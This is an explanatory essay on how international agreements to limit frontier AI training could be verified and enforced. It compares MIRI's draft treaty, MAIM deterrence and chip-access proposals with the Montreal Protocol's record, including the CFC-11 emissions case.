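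Inspectors need to know where chips are before they can check what the chips are doing. Owners would declare their clusters, and officials would compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales records, electricity use and satellite images. One H100 draws about as much power as an average American home, so a site with 100,000 of them is hard to hide. Smaller clusters are much harder to find, and smuggling leaves gaps in the sales records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

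Their timetable begins with the largest sites.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time needed to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Monitoring should begin by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer, each date in the timetable falls at about the time when a cluster of that size could finish a forbidden run. Article V is stricter, giving governments 120 days to register every covered cluster, but the timetable is based on the expectation that they will miss that deadline. The largest sites are the difficulty, because 100,000 chips could break the AI limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in an afternoon. By comparison, the IAEA aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within a month. Passing the AI limit would not by itself create a superintelligence,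 but the same site could do a hundred times as much computation in 12 days.

Scher and colleagues considered destroying the existing chips. A violator might then need a decade or more to build new infrastructure, which would give other countries time to intervene. They decided against it because the world would lose the use of current AI, and they are optimistic that close monitoring can make up for the shorter warning time if the chips are kept.

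New chips are easier to track than old ones. Nvidia designs most of the new chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Scher estimated that about three factories produce all the processors, so inspectors could record every chip that leaves. However, China is building its own supply chain, and inspectors would need the same access there.

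Inspectors must then distinguish training from permitted work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. The operator of a data centre logs what its chips did, inspectors verify the log, and the unexplained hours must be too few for a forbidden training run. A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 28 hours to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so inspectors have to account for more than 96 percent of its capacity over a 30-day month. If the operator can save a training run's progress and resume later, they have to account for about 99.7 percent over a year.

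One way to verify the log is to rerun a sample of the declared work and see whether the results match. Both governments would have to trust the data centre doing the reruns not to leak their models and data, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve.

Slowing the connections between chips may be more practical. In a large training run, groups of chips constantly exchange updates to the model, whereas a model that answers questions sends out little more than text. Inspectors could leave a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a slow link to the outside, so the chips could serve users but contribute little to a larger training run. This would stop working if developers learned to train efficiently over slow links, which is one reason to restrict research on distributed training.

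*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could use these almost immediately, though nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose its staff for loyalty. A determined state could probably evade the technical ones until engineers solve a long list of problems. Baker and colleagues also considered larger violations, with thousands of chips running for several months, whereas 1,000 chips could breach MIRI's limit in 12 days.

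Under Article VII of the draft, if the Technical Body cannot tell whether a cluster is complying, the owner must switch it off. The burden of uncertainty therefore falls on the owner, who has a good reason to let inspectors in. Scher and Thiergart think that physical access to data centres can often substitute for verification technology that does not exist yet.

The draft treaty assumes that running existing models is harmless. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought this was mostly true, but warned that once AI could do much of the work of AI research, inspectors would also have to police inference, which is far more intrusive. AI companies have since handed more of their research to their own models, so the draft's simpler regime may already be out of date.

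### One suspected breach, article by article

Suppose an engineer in a member country other than the United States or China discovers that her employer is training a model on 2,000 undeclared H100s. The run will pass 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about six days.

Article X of the draft treaty gives whistleblowers a confidential channel to the Technical Body and requires members to protect them from retaliation and offer them asylum. The Technical Body must pass on everything it receives to the United States and China, whose intelligence agencies can compare it with what they know. Under Article XI, any concerned member can then ask the accused government for an explanation. That government has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it.

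If the answer is unsatisfactory, the member can ask for a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once both founders approve, the accused government must let the inspectors in within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. By this point at least six days have passed and the run has finished. The Council could skip the exchange of letters and order an inspection at once, and probably would if the evidence were good.

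Article II presumes that anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors do not have to work out what the model was for. Baruch's plan had a similar rule for nuclear plants.

If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what Article XII calls Protective Actions. These include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A member may also take them without the Council's permission if it has "credible evidence" and the action is necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, it must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It has to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and the other members promise not to retaliate. Members can therefore respond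 quickly, but the attacker judges its own evidence, because the Council reviews the action only afterwards.

Leaving the agreement would not protect the accused country. Article XV requires 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT, and the departing country must use that time to surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. If it later works towards superintelligence, members may still attack its facilities.

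### Who would punish a founder?

If the 2,000 chips were in Nevada or Inner Mongolia, the engineer's report would still reach both capitals, but an inspection would need the consent of both founders, and the text doesn't require an accused member to abstain. Each founder could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, a finding that it had broken the rules, a call for sanctions, and any criticism of an attack it had carried out. Article VII allows for devices that would let the Council switch off chips remotely, but the Council could use them only if both founders agreed.

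*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a variant on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would instead create a 15-member council that includes the five permanent members of the Security Council and can order an inspection by majority vote. Neither founder, the United States or China, could block an inspection alone. But both would have to let other countries outvote them on access to their most sensitive sites, which is close to what the Soviet Union refused in 1946. Even then, a vote would not by itself get inspectors into a guarded American or Chinese facility.

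The other founder would therefore have to punish the violator. It could impose trade sanctions, though neither country depends on the other as Taiwan depended on the United States. Suppliers such as Taiwan and the Netherlands could withhold chips and chipmaking machines, but the violator would keep the chips it already had. The other founder could also sabotage or bomb the site. Article XII would then oblige the violator, a nuclear-armed country, not to regard this as a provocation, but neither government could safely count on that promise.

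Resuming its own training would be a much less dangerous response. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, in a post on the forum LessWrong, acknowledges that states with their own hardware may abandon the agreement and join the race if they are not certain they can stop an unauthorized project. Reciprocity would therefore restrain the founders in practice, and enforcement would apply mostly to other states.

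Reciprocity is weak support for such a deep halt unless both governments also fear superintelligence itself. Scher pointed out that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, whereas an uncontrollable superintelligence would kill its owner too. Leaders who believed this would be playing the assurance game, and inspections would mainly need to reassure them that the other side had halted. The preamble assumes this belief, describing the parties as "alarmed" at the prospect of everyone's death. Evidence of violations also depends partly on this fear, because the drafters expect whistleblowers to come forward in a world frightened enough to sign such a treaty.

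Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025. They sketch a path that starts with hotlines, exchanges of information about data centres and advance notice of large training runs. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should persuade leaders to go further. But a leader who accepted that figure might still be attracted by a 90 percent chance of lasting dominance, and would then have the preferences of a player in the prisoner's dilemma.

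### Could two countries bring in the rest?

The drafters expect nearly every other state to follow the founders. They need this because they estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Members could keep their AI chips, buy new ones and go on running existing models, all of which the coalition would try to prevent outsiders from doing. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also proposes access to shared computing clusters and technical help for poorer countries, with the founders covering much of the early cost of monitoring. Countries that joined for these reasons would be complying from mutual benefit. The coalition could also ban imports of AI services from outsiders and, if that failed, impose wider sanctions.

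The nuclear record partly supports the claim. American pressure got South Korea and Taiwan to give up their nuclear weapons programs because they depended on the United States, and most countries with many AI chips depend on trade with the United States, China or both. Chips also wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so a country without new supplies would fall behind even if nobody seized its existing chips.

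But the founders do not own the whole supply chain. They would need Taiwan in particular, which China does not recognize as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the NPT. Those inspectors work for an international agency, the IAEA, but some of the officials checking Taiwan's chip factories might work for the Chinese government.

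Other countries may also resent the arrangement. It is fairer than the NPT in one respect, because the founders would accept the same limits on training as everyone else. But a Brazilian university that wanted to train a model on 16 chips for a little over a week would need the signatures of an American and a Chinese official, and Brazil would have no comparable say over American or Chinese laboratories.

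The hardest cases are states that do not respond to pressure. The MIRI Technical Governance Team cites North Korea and Iran as good examples of how the world can deal with countries that seek dangerous technology, but North Korea has nuclear weapons. The NPT is still useful despite that failure, but a ban on superintelligence might not be useful after a similar one, because Scher and colleagues themselves compare a single superintelligence built outside the agreement to a mass thermonuclear exchange. Their best reply is that advanced chips are extremely hard to make, so an isolated state would have to smuggle them. A state protected by a founder would be more troublesome, because it could host secret work on that founder's behalf and the founder could veto any collective response.

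### Other treaties, and sabotage without one

Other campaigners would rely less on force. In *A Narrow Path* (2024), Andrea Miotti and colleagues propose to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. They would license AI development, limit computation and ban particular kinds of system, such as AIs that improve other AIs or can break out of the environment they run in. Such a ban addresses the danger more directly than a FLOP limit, and it would still apply if training came to need less computation. But it is harder to verify, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can establish what a model can do. Like the MIRI draft, the plan depends on leaders who already want to prevent superintelligence.

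The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose at the end of their review, requires less at the start. Instead of banning models above its compute threshold, it would have a network of national AI safety institutes audit the models and the companies' security. The institutes could pause development if the risk became unacceptable. Countries lose little by joining, so the treaty begins as what Downs and colleagues call a shallow agreement. It becomes deep when the institutes order a pause, and by then the leading country may think it is close to winning.

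Scher and colleagues object to waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and because governments that waited would have to control inference as well as training. Supporters of a conditional treaty can answer that governments will not agree to a halt until the danger is visible, and that alarming test results might create the common fear that the MIRI draft assumes. Much depends on whether such results would arrive in time and whether both governments would interpret them the same way.

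*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, relies on deterrence rather than a treaty to restrain states. It argues that rivals will sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, and that fear of sabotage can hold every state back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would start with espionage and covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. The three think that the great powers are already in roughly this position. They want to make it more stable, for example by having states agree on the steps of escalation and build data centres far from cities.

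MAIM relies almost entirely on enforcement. It requires no trust or shared view of extinction, because a state that fears only its rival's supremacy has enough reason to sabotage the rival's project. But there is no agreed limit, so neither side knows when to expect an attack. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that states can see each other's progress well enough. They might miss a decisive advance in algorithms, or attack because of a false alarm. Sabotage could also start a war, and it may achieve little if the target has copied its model elsewhere. Defenders of MAIM can reply that nuclear deterrence also survived poor information and vague red lines, and that the United States and China may never agree to a treaty.

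Enforcing the MIRI draft against a founder would be much like MAIM. Trade sanctions and a halt to chip sales would leave the founder's existing chips running, so only sabotage or an attack by the other founder could stop a forbidden project quickly. The draft improves on MAIM because both sides would know the limit in advance and inspectors would supply better evidence than spies alone. But each country would have to gather its large clusters in declared facilities, where a rival could destroy them more easily. Scher and colleagues count this as a benefit, since the prospect of a successful strike deters cheating. They also cite the June 2025 attacks on Iran as a precedent for Protective Actions, but those attacks may make a government hesitate to give its main rival a list of its data centres.

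## The Montreal Protocol: making membership pay

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, relies far more on mutual benefit than the nuclear treaty does. Every country has ratified it. Its parties have phased out 99.5 percent of the chemicals that deplete ozone, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and nobody has used force to make them comply.

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Governments responded with the Vienna Convention of 1985. Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* (2025) describes it as a framework for research, observation and scientific assessment. The convention set no limits on CFCs, but it gave governments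 shared evidence and a place to negotiate. Two months after the convention, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring.

At Montreal, the United States wanted to cut CFCs by 95 percent, and the European Community wanted only a freeze. They settled on a 50 percent cut by 1998. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein (2011) attributes Britain's caution to concern for its chemical company ICI. In 1986, American manufacturers had become more willing to accept controls, apparently because they were making progress on substitutes.

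### Why the United States gained from acting alone

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had estimated what the Protocol would be worth to the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars. The economist Scott Barrett reports the figures in his book *Environment and Statecraft* (2005), and Sunstein reproduces them.

| | Everyone joins the Protocol | The United States makes the same cuts alone |
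|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefit | 3,554 | 1,352 |

Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer. The EPA projected more than five million deaths from it by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if CFC use fell by half. Projections that far ahead are easy to dispute, and Sunstein concedes that the EPA may have wanted the agreement to look good. But even if the agency had overstated the benefits fiftyfold, the benefits of acting alone would still have exceeded the costs.

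The United States did better by cutting CFCs regardless of what other countries did, at least if the benefits of American and foreign cuts simply add up. Its situation was therefore neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game. On the same assumption, other countries' cuts were worth another $2,202 billion to the United States, so it needed a treaty mainly to get them to cut, since it already had reason to make its own cuts.

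Other governments had less reason to act. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, an economic study of the Protocol, estimates that without it CFC production would have tripled over fifty years. It also finds that the greatest costs fell on developing countries, whose use of CFCs would otherwise have grown as they became richer. If this is right, the Protocol changed behaviour a great deal, and easy rules alone do not explain its good compliance record.

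### How the Protocol is put together

The Protocol sets dates by which each party must reduce its production and consumption of each chemical. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so a country can't meet its limits by closing its factories and importing instead. The parties soon tightened the schedule. Rich countries gave up almost all new CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Two-thirds of the parties, including a majority of both rich and developing countries, can speed up the schedule for a chemical already on the list, and the change binds all parties. This lets the parties respond to new science without waiting for every parliament to ratify a new treaty.

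The schedules rely mostly on mutual benefit. The limits did not apply until at least 11 countries, representing two-thirds of the world's consumption, had joined, so governments could promise cuts without fear of making them alone. CFC manufacturers also gained, because they were the companies best placed to make the replacements and could see from the schedules when their new market would open.

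The Protocol gave developing countries ten more years to comply, during which they could increase their use of the controlled chemicals up to a fixed level. They had argued, reasonably, that rich countries had caused the problem. The delay increased the benefit of membership by making it cheaper to join, and it probably also helped shared purpose by making the rules seem fairer. Unlike the NPT, the Protocol eventually puts all its members under the same limits.

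In 1990 the parties added the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay for developing countries to comply. Economists call it a *side payment* when a country that gains a lot from an agreement gives part of its gain to one that would otherwise lose by joining. The fund began with $240 million and had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. Later contributions have more than doubled that total. The payments are another case of mutual benefit, since a country that leaves loses them.

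That benefit has just shrunk. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) puts the fund's budget for 2024–2026 at a record $965 million. The treaty's experts estimated that the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for the next three years, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new money. Much of the funding is for reducing hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties added them to the Protocol in 2016 through the Kigali Amendment. If developing countries start to miss their HFC targets over the next few years, that would suggest that much of their compliance had depended on the payments.

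Two parts of the Protocol look more like enforcement. The first bans trade with non-members in the controlled chemicals and in products containing them, such as refrigerators. The parties considered extending the ban to products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, but gave up because customs officers could not have identified such products. By the test used here, the trade ban is closer to mutual benefit, because non-members lose access to the members' market only for the goods the treaty covers. Barrett, however, calls it enforcement.

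The other is the procedure for a member that misses its targets, which begins with help. A government can report its own difficulties to a committee of ten parties, which works out a plan with it. The parties can then offer money and technical advice, issue a caution, or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty. In 1995 Russia announced that it couldn't stop making CFCs by the 1996 deadline. The parties restricted its exports while foreign donors paid to close its factories, and production there ended around 2000. The case fits Chayes and Chayes's account of noncompliance, since Russia was short of money and had no particular wish to cheat, but the help still came with conditions.

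### Joining as a tipping problem

In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) explains why an agreement like this is hard to sustain without additional measures. An agreement is *self-enforcing* if each party prefers to join and keep it without an outside authority compelling them to. Barrett models a prisoner's dilemma with many players and proves that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation through such an agreement. Depending on the problem, the limit can be fewer than three countries or at least 200.

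As with AI training, reciprocity is hard to aim at a single offender. If one country in 190 kept making CFCs, the others would damage the ozone layer they also depend on by making more in return, so they would probably let the violation go unpunished. A trade limit, however, can target the countries that stay outside the treaty.

Suppose there are ten identical countries. Each country that joins gives every other country a benefit of 2, whether or not the other has joined. Joining leaves a country 4 worse off, after counting the benefit it gets from its own cuts. Without trade limits, a country is always better off by 4 if it stays out, so nobody joins and everyone gets 0. If all ten joined, each would get 14.

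Now suppose members ban trade in the controlled goods with non-members, and that this trade is worth 1 per partner. A country that joins early loses this trade with the many countries still outside, while one that stays out after all the others have joined loses it with all of them.

| Other countries that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13 | 0 |
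| 3 | −4 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 9 | 14 | 9 |

A country still does slightly better by staying out when six others have joined. The tipping point is seven members, after which each remaining country does better by joining. Membership will therefore settle at either zero or ten, much as two players in the assurance game settle on both limiting or both racing.

Several things helped the Protocol reach its tipping point. Countries like the United States had reason to join whatever the others did, and the minimum membership rule reassured countries whose decision depended on the others. Side payments also lower the tipping point. If the fund covers the whole cost of 4, a country in the example prefers to join once five others have joined.

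Real countries differ in size, and those with large home markets have less to fear from losing trade. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* recounts that India was planning to expand its CFC production and at first refused to join. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the fund was created. The payments may have mattered more to both than the trade ban, though countries outside the agreement also stood to lose more trade as membership grew.

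The threat also had to be believable. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that it was, because of *leakage*. If members cut production but kept buying from non-members, factories would move to those countries and undo the cuts. Members therefore had their own reasons to stop the trade. He contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Under Kyoto, a country that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the country could refuse to accept a limit for that period unless the limit was generous enough to cancel out the penalty.

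According to Barrett, members never had to impose the trade ban on anyone. We would expect this if the threat worked, but it also makes the threat's effect hard to measure, as with the American threats of sanctions that kept some states from seeking nuclear weapons. We can't observe what the fund would have achieved in the 1990s without the ban.

### CFC-11 as a test

Cheating did occur with CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam. CFC-11 survives in the atmosphere for about 50 years, so roughly 2 percent of it breaks down each year. If the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes, the stock should fall by about 100,000 tonnes a year. If it falls by only 35,000, someone must have released 65,000. Scientists can therefore estimate the world's emissions without relying on government reports.

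In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. Changes in the winds could explain part of the slowdown, but the researchers estimated that annual emissions had also risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, while governments were reporting almost no production. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then sent investigators to Chinese foam manufacturers, several of which said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper.

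Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the source in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019). Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan had recorded higher CFC-11 concentrations when the wind blew from certain parts of China. The team used weather models to trace the gas back and found that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly in Shandong and Hebei provinces. This rise accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase.

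Chinese officials inspected factories and prosecuted some offenders. In 2021 the scientists reported that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and that emissions from eastern China had returned to roughly their pre-2013 level. According to South Sudan News Agency's *Scientists said the recovery of the ozone layer is back on track*, Durwood Zaelke, who heads an environmental institute in Washington, credited the monitoring and noted that the offenders had changed course without admitting guilt.

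The measurements proved that someone was breaking the rules, but they could not identify a factory or show whether any official knew about it. They couldn't account for the rest of the increase, because large parts of the world are too far from a suitable station. They also couldn't show how much CFC-11 the factories had made, since most of it stays in the foam for years and leaks out slowly. The cheating had gone on for about five years before anyone published evidence of it.

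China stopped the emissions without any trade sanctions or formal finding of non-compliance. It had taken money from the fund to close its CFC plants, so it risked embarrassment and perhaps losing future payments. But the Chinese government had little to gain from the cheating, which mainly saved small manufacturers money. The episode is therefore good evidence that the Protocol can deal with firms that evade their own government, but rather weak evidence about what would happen if a powerful government wanted to cheat.

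A similar discrepancy remains unresolved. Measurements show more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, than countries report emitting. In November 2026 the parties encouraged governments to share data voluntarily and asked for more scientific analysis. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions.

### The ozone layer today

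A scientific panel assesses the ozone layer every four years. In its 2022 assessment, the panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The executive summary of the next assessment is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

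Other recent estimates are somewhat later. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that researchers expect the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that space debris and leaks of ozone-depleting feedstocks could delay global recovery by up to a decade. Feedstocks are chemicals that factories use up in making other products, and the Protocol largely exempts them.

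The size of the hole in a single year is a poor measure of the treaty's effect. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because an unusually strong polar vortex, the belt of wind around Antarctica, favoured ozone loss. Levels of ozone-depleting chemicals are a better guide. IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025) quotes Montzka as saying that these levels have fallen over Antarctica by about a third since 2000, relative to levels before the hole appeared.

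### Why ozone was an easier problem

Barrett admits that the starting conditions were unusually favourable, though he thinks the problem looks easy only in hindsight. Ozone loss harmed every country, and relatively few chemical companies made most of the CFCs. Substitutes were cheaper than expected, so people could keep their refrigerators. A government that cheated would have got slightly cheaper goods, such as foam, but no military advantage over its rivals.

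Frontier AI lacks most of these advantages. Few companies can train the largest models, but a country that stops training them has no substitute with the same capabilities. A forbidden training run also leaves no trace in the atmosphere that other countries could measure. And many officials think the leader in AI will gain power over everyone else.

In the tipping example, a country that stays out when all nine others have joined loses 9 in trade, so it will join only if its loss from giving up the technology is less than 9. If that loss is greater, even exclusion by all nine won't persuade it to join. Similarly, denying AI chips to outsiders wouldn't persuade a government to join if it valued an AI lead more than access to the members' chips.

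## Chips and market access in return for safety rules

Few governments have a realistic chance of leading in AI. Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia will probably keep buying their best chips and models abroad, so reliable access to foreign suppliers may be worth more to them than the freedom to train without rules. Several proposals since 2023 try to use access as an incentive. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, and in return they could buy advanced chips, use leading models or sell to one another's customers. A member that broke the rules would lose this access, so these proposals rest mainly on mutual benefit.

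### Chips for countries with certified regulation

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT's restriction on nuclear exports to countries without safeguards. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a country until a new International AI Agency had certified that country's regulation of frontier training. The chips and the machines for making them come mainly from the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so only a few governments would have to agree to withhold them.

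A country that left, or lost its certificate, could keep its chips but could not buy new ones. Belfield also relies on old chips soon becoming obsolete, whereas highly enriched uranium would still work in a bomb after twenty years in storage. The country could regain access by meeting the standards again, which gives it a reason to correct a breach.

The suppliers also need a reason to take part, since they would give up sales. Belfield argues that governments with strict rules for their own AI companies will not want to equip a "compute haven", a country that attracts developers with lax rules. This resembles Barrett's argument that members of the Montreal Protocol had their own reasons to stop trading CFCs with outsiders. But the CFC manufacturers had substitutes to sell, whereas a chip company that turns away a customer may simply lose the sale. Selling uncertified countries chips with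 slow chip-to-chip connections would partly remedy this, since such chips are of little use for large training runs.

Belfield would build the system in stages. Companies would first record every transfer of an advanced chip, and reports from six of them (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start. Auditors would then check random samples for missing chips. Later chips would have built-in security features. One feature would estimate a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded signal. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 5 milliseconds can be no more than about 500 km from the sender.

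Another feature would make a chip slow down or stop unless an outside authority kept renewing its licence. A country that left the agreement could then lose the use of its existing chips as well as the right to buy new ones. This risk would give it a much stronger reason to stay, but governments may hesitate to run hospitals and banks on hardware that a foreign authority can switch off.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a wider exchange. The United States and its allies, which contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the AI chip supply chain, would regulate frontier AI, share its benefits with poorer members, and deny outsiders chips, cloud computing and high-risk models. Most countries that accepted the same commitments could join. An international body would write the standards and national governments would apply them. The body's experts would inspect members, members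 would review one another, and the most powerful members would also use their intelligence agencies and diplomats. A country that broke the rules would risk expulsion and losing access to hardware and software.

O'Keefe expects this to work best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. A government might instead go easy on a company it sees as a national champion, or build advanced AI itself. The plan could also restrain Saudi Arabia much more easily than the United States, its main sponsor, because expulsion is a poor threat against a country whose companies design the leading chips and run the largest cloud services.

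### Certifying whole countries, as in aviation

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries. It would check whether each government's rules and regulators met a minimum standard. National regulators would oversee the companies, so foreign inspectors would have less need to see developers' secrets. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. A country that left the organization would lose customers for its AI products and perhaps its chip supply.

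The precedent is civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise their airlines and publishes the results, but leaves grounding planes to national regulators. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's supervision falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet the ICAO minimum. So even a government that cares little about safety has to supervise its airlines properly if it wants them to reach these markets.

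Certifying countries puts pressure on the people who can change the rules, but a developer with excellent safety practices would lose its export markets if its government failed the audit. The developer could lobby for better regulation or move abroad, and either would probably help the agreement.

Each member might still prefer to leave enforcement to the others, because turning away a trading partner costs money. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. A country that kept trading with an uncertified partner would then risk its own certificate, so members could avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together. This works best when the excluded partner is small. If China were uncertified, members would have to choose between trading with China and trading with the rest of the club in the goods concerned, and some might choose China.

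The import ban is also harder to apply to AI than to airlines. Officials can inspect a plane when it lands, but a car designed with help from an uncertified model looks like any other car. The proposed Montreal Protocol ban on electronics cleaned with CFCs failed for the same reason, and the problem would affect much more of the economy with AI. Banning the AI services themselves or limiting chip exports would be simpler.

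The proposal by Trager and colleagues covers only civilian AI. They expect limits on military AI to take longer and hope that civilian rules will serve as a trial for them. Starting with civilian AI is sensible, but a government could escape the rules by taking over a company's most dangerous project.

### Middle powers and their markets

Countries that make neither leading AI models nor advanced chips can still set conditions on sales to their customers. In October 2026 Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed in Project Syndicate that middle powers, such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union, should do this together. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), AI companies would have to test their models before release and accept independent audits in order to sell in the combined market. The governments would also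 share testing facilities and incident reports. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for closer coordination and an international AI agency. LaForge and Orr want the middle powers to have an agenda ready for the Geneva AI summit in June 2027.

In this arrangement, members offer market access to companies that follow safety rules, and independent auditors check compliance. Most of these companies are American or Chinese. A company that refused would lose customers. Most would probably comply, because testing costs far less than access to such a large market is worth. But they would not stop frontier training in return for access, because the lead they hope to gain may be worth more to them than these customers. The condition also applies only when a company sells a model, so a company could still train a dangerous model and use it internally.

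A country that left the group would lose the shared facilities and reports. But if a company withheld its newest model from the group, the first member to drop the tests could get that model before the others. The group therefore needs its members to value the common rules more than getting a model a few months early, or to expect that a defector would lose access to the others' markets.

The members would first have to agree on which models to test. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that nearly all of the twenty jurisdictions regulate the same four functions in similar terms but differ on almost everything else. Of the seventeen that define general-purpose AI, fifteen do so only by describing it in words or naming the kind of content it produces, while the European Union and South Korea also set a numerical threshold. A model could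 therefore need testing in South Korea but not in another member country. Members could follow the example of aviation, where countries share a minimum standard and can add their own rules, but they would still have to write that standard.

### What the leading countries could share

Market access means little to a country with few AI products to sell. Leading countries would have to offer it *benefit-sharing* instead, which *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines as efforts to speed up other countries' access to AI's economic and social benefits. Leading countries could share the resources for building AI, such as computing capacity, data, trained staff and knowledge of training methods. They could provide access to finished models, perhaps at a lower price. Or they could share the money AI makes, for example by taxing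 AI companies and increasing foreign aid, or by having a public fund buy shares in the companies and distribute the dividends abroad.

Supporters of benefit-sharing have different aims. Some want to reduce poverty, and cash may serve that best because people can spend it on what they need. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month, at least a fifth of the average income in the poorest countries. About a third of the world's people had no reliable internet connection. Other supporters want countries to be able to build and regulate technology themselves, which takes computing capacity and skilled people. Leading governments may care most about allies, export markets and compliance with safety rules.

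These aims can conflict, because a country seeking independence wants benefits it can keep, while a government that shares them in return for compliance wants to be able to withdraw them.

| What a country receives | How the supplier could withdraw it | What the country would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Close the account | Models it has already trained |
| Use of a model on the developer's servers | Close the account | Very little |
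| Ordinary chips | Stop new deliveries | Working chips that become outdated |
| An open-weight model | Impossible after release | The model |
| Annual payments | Stop paying | Money already received |

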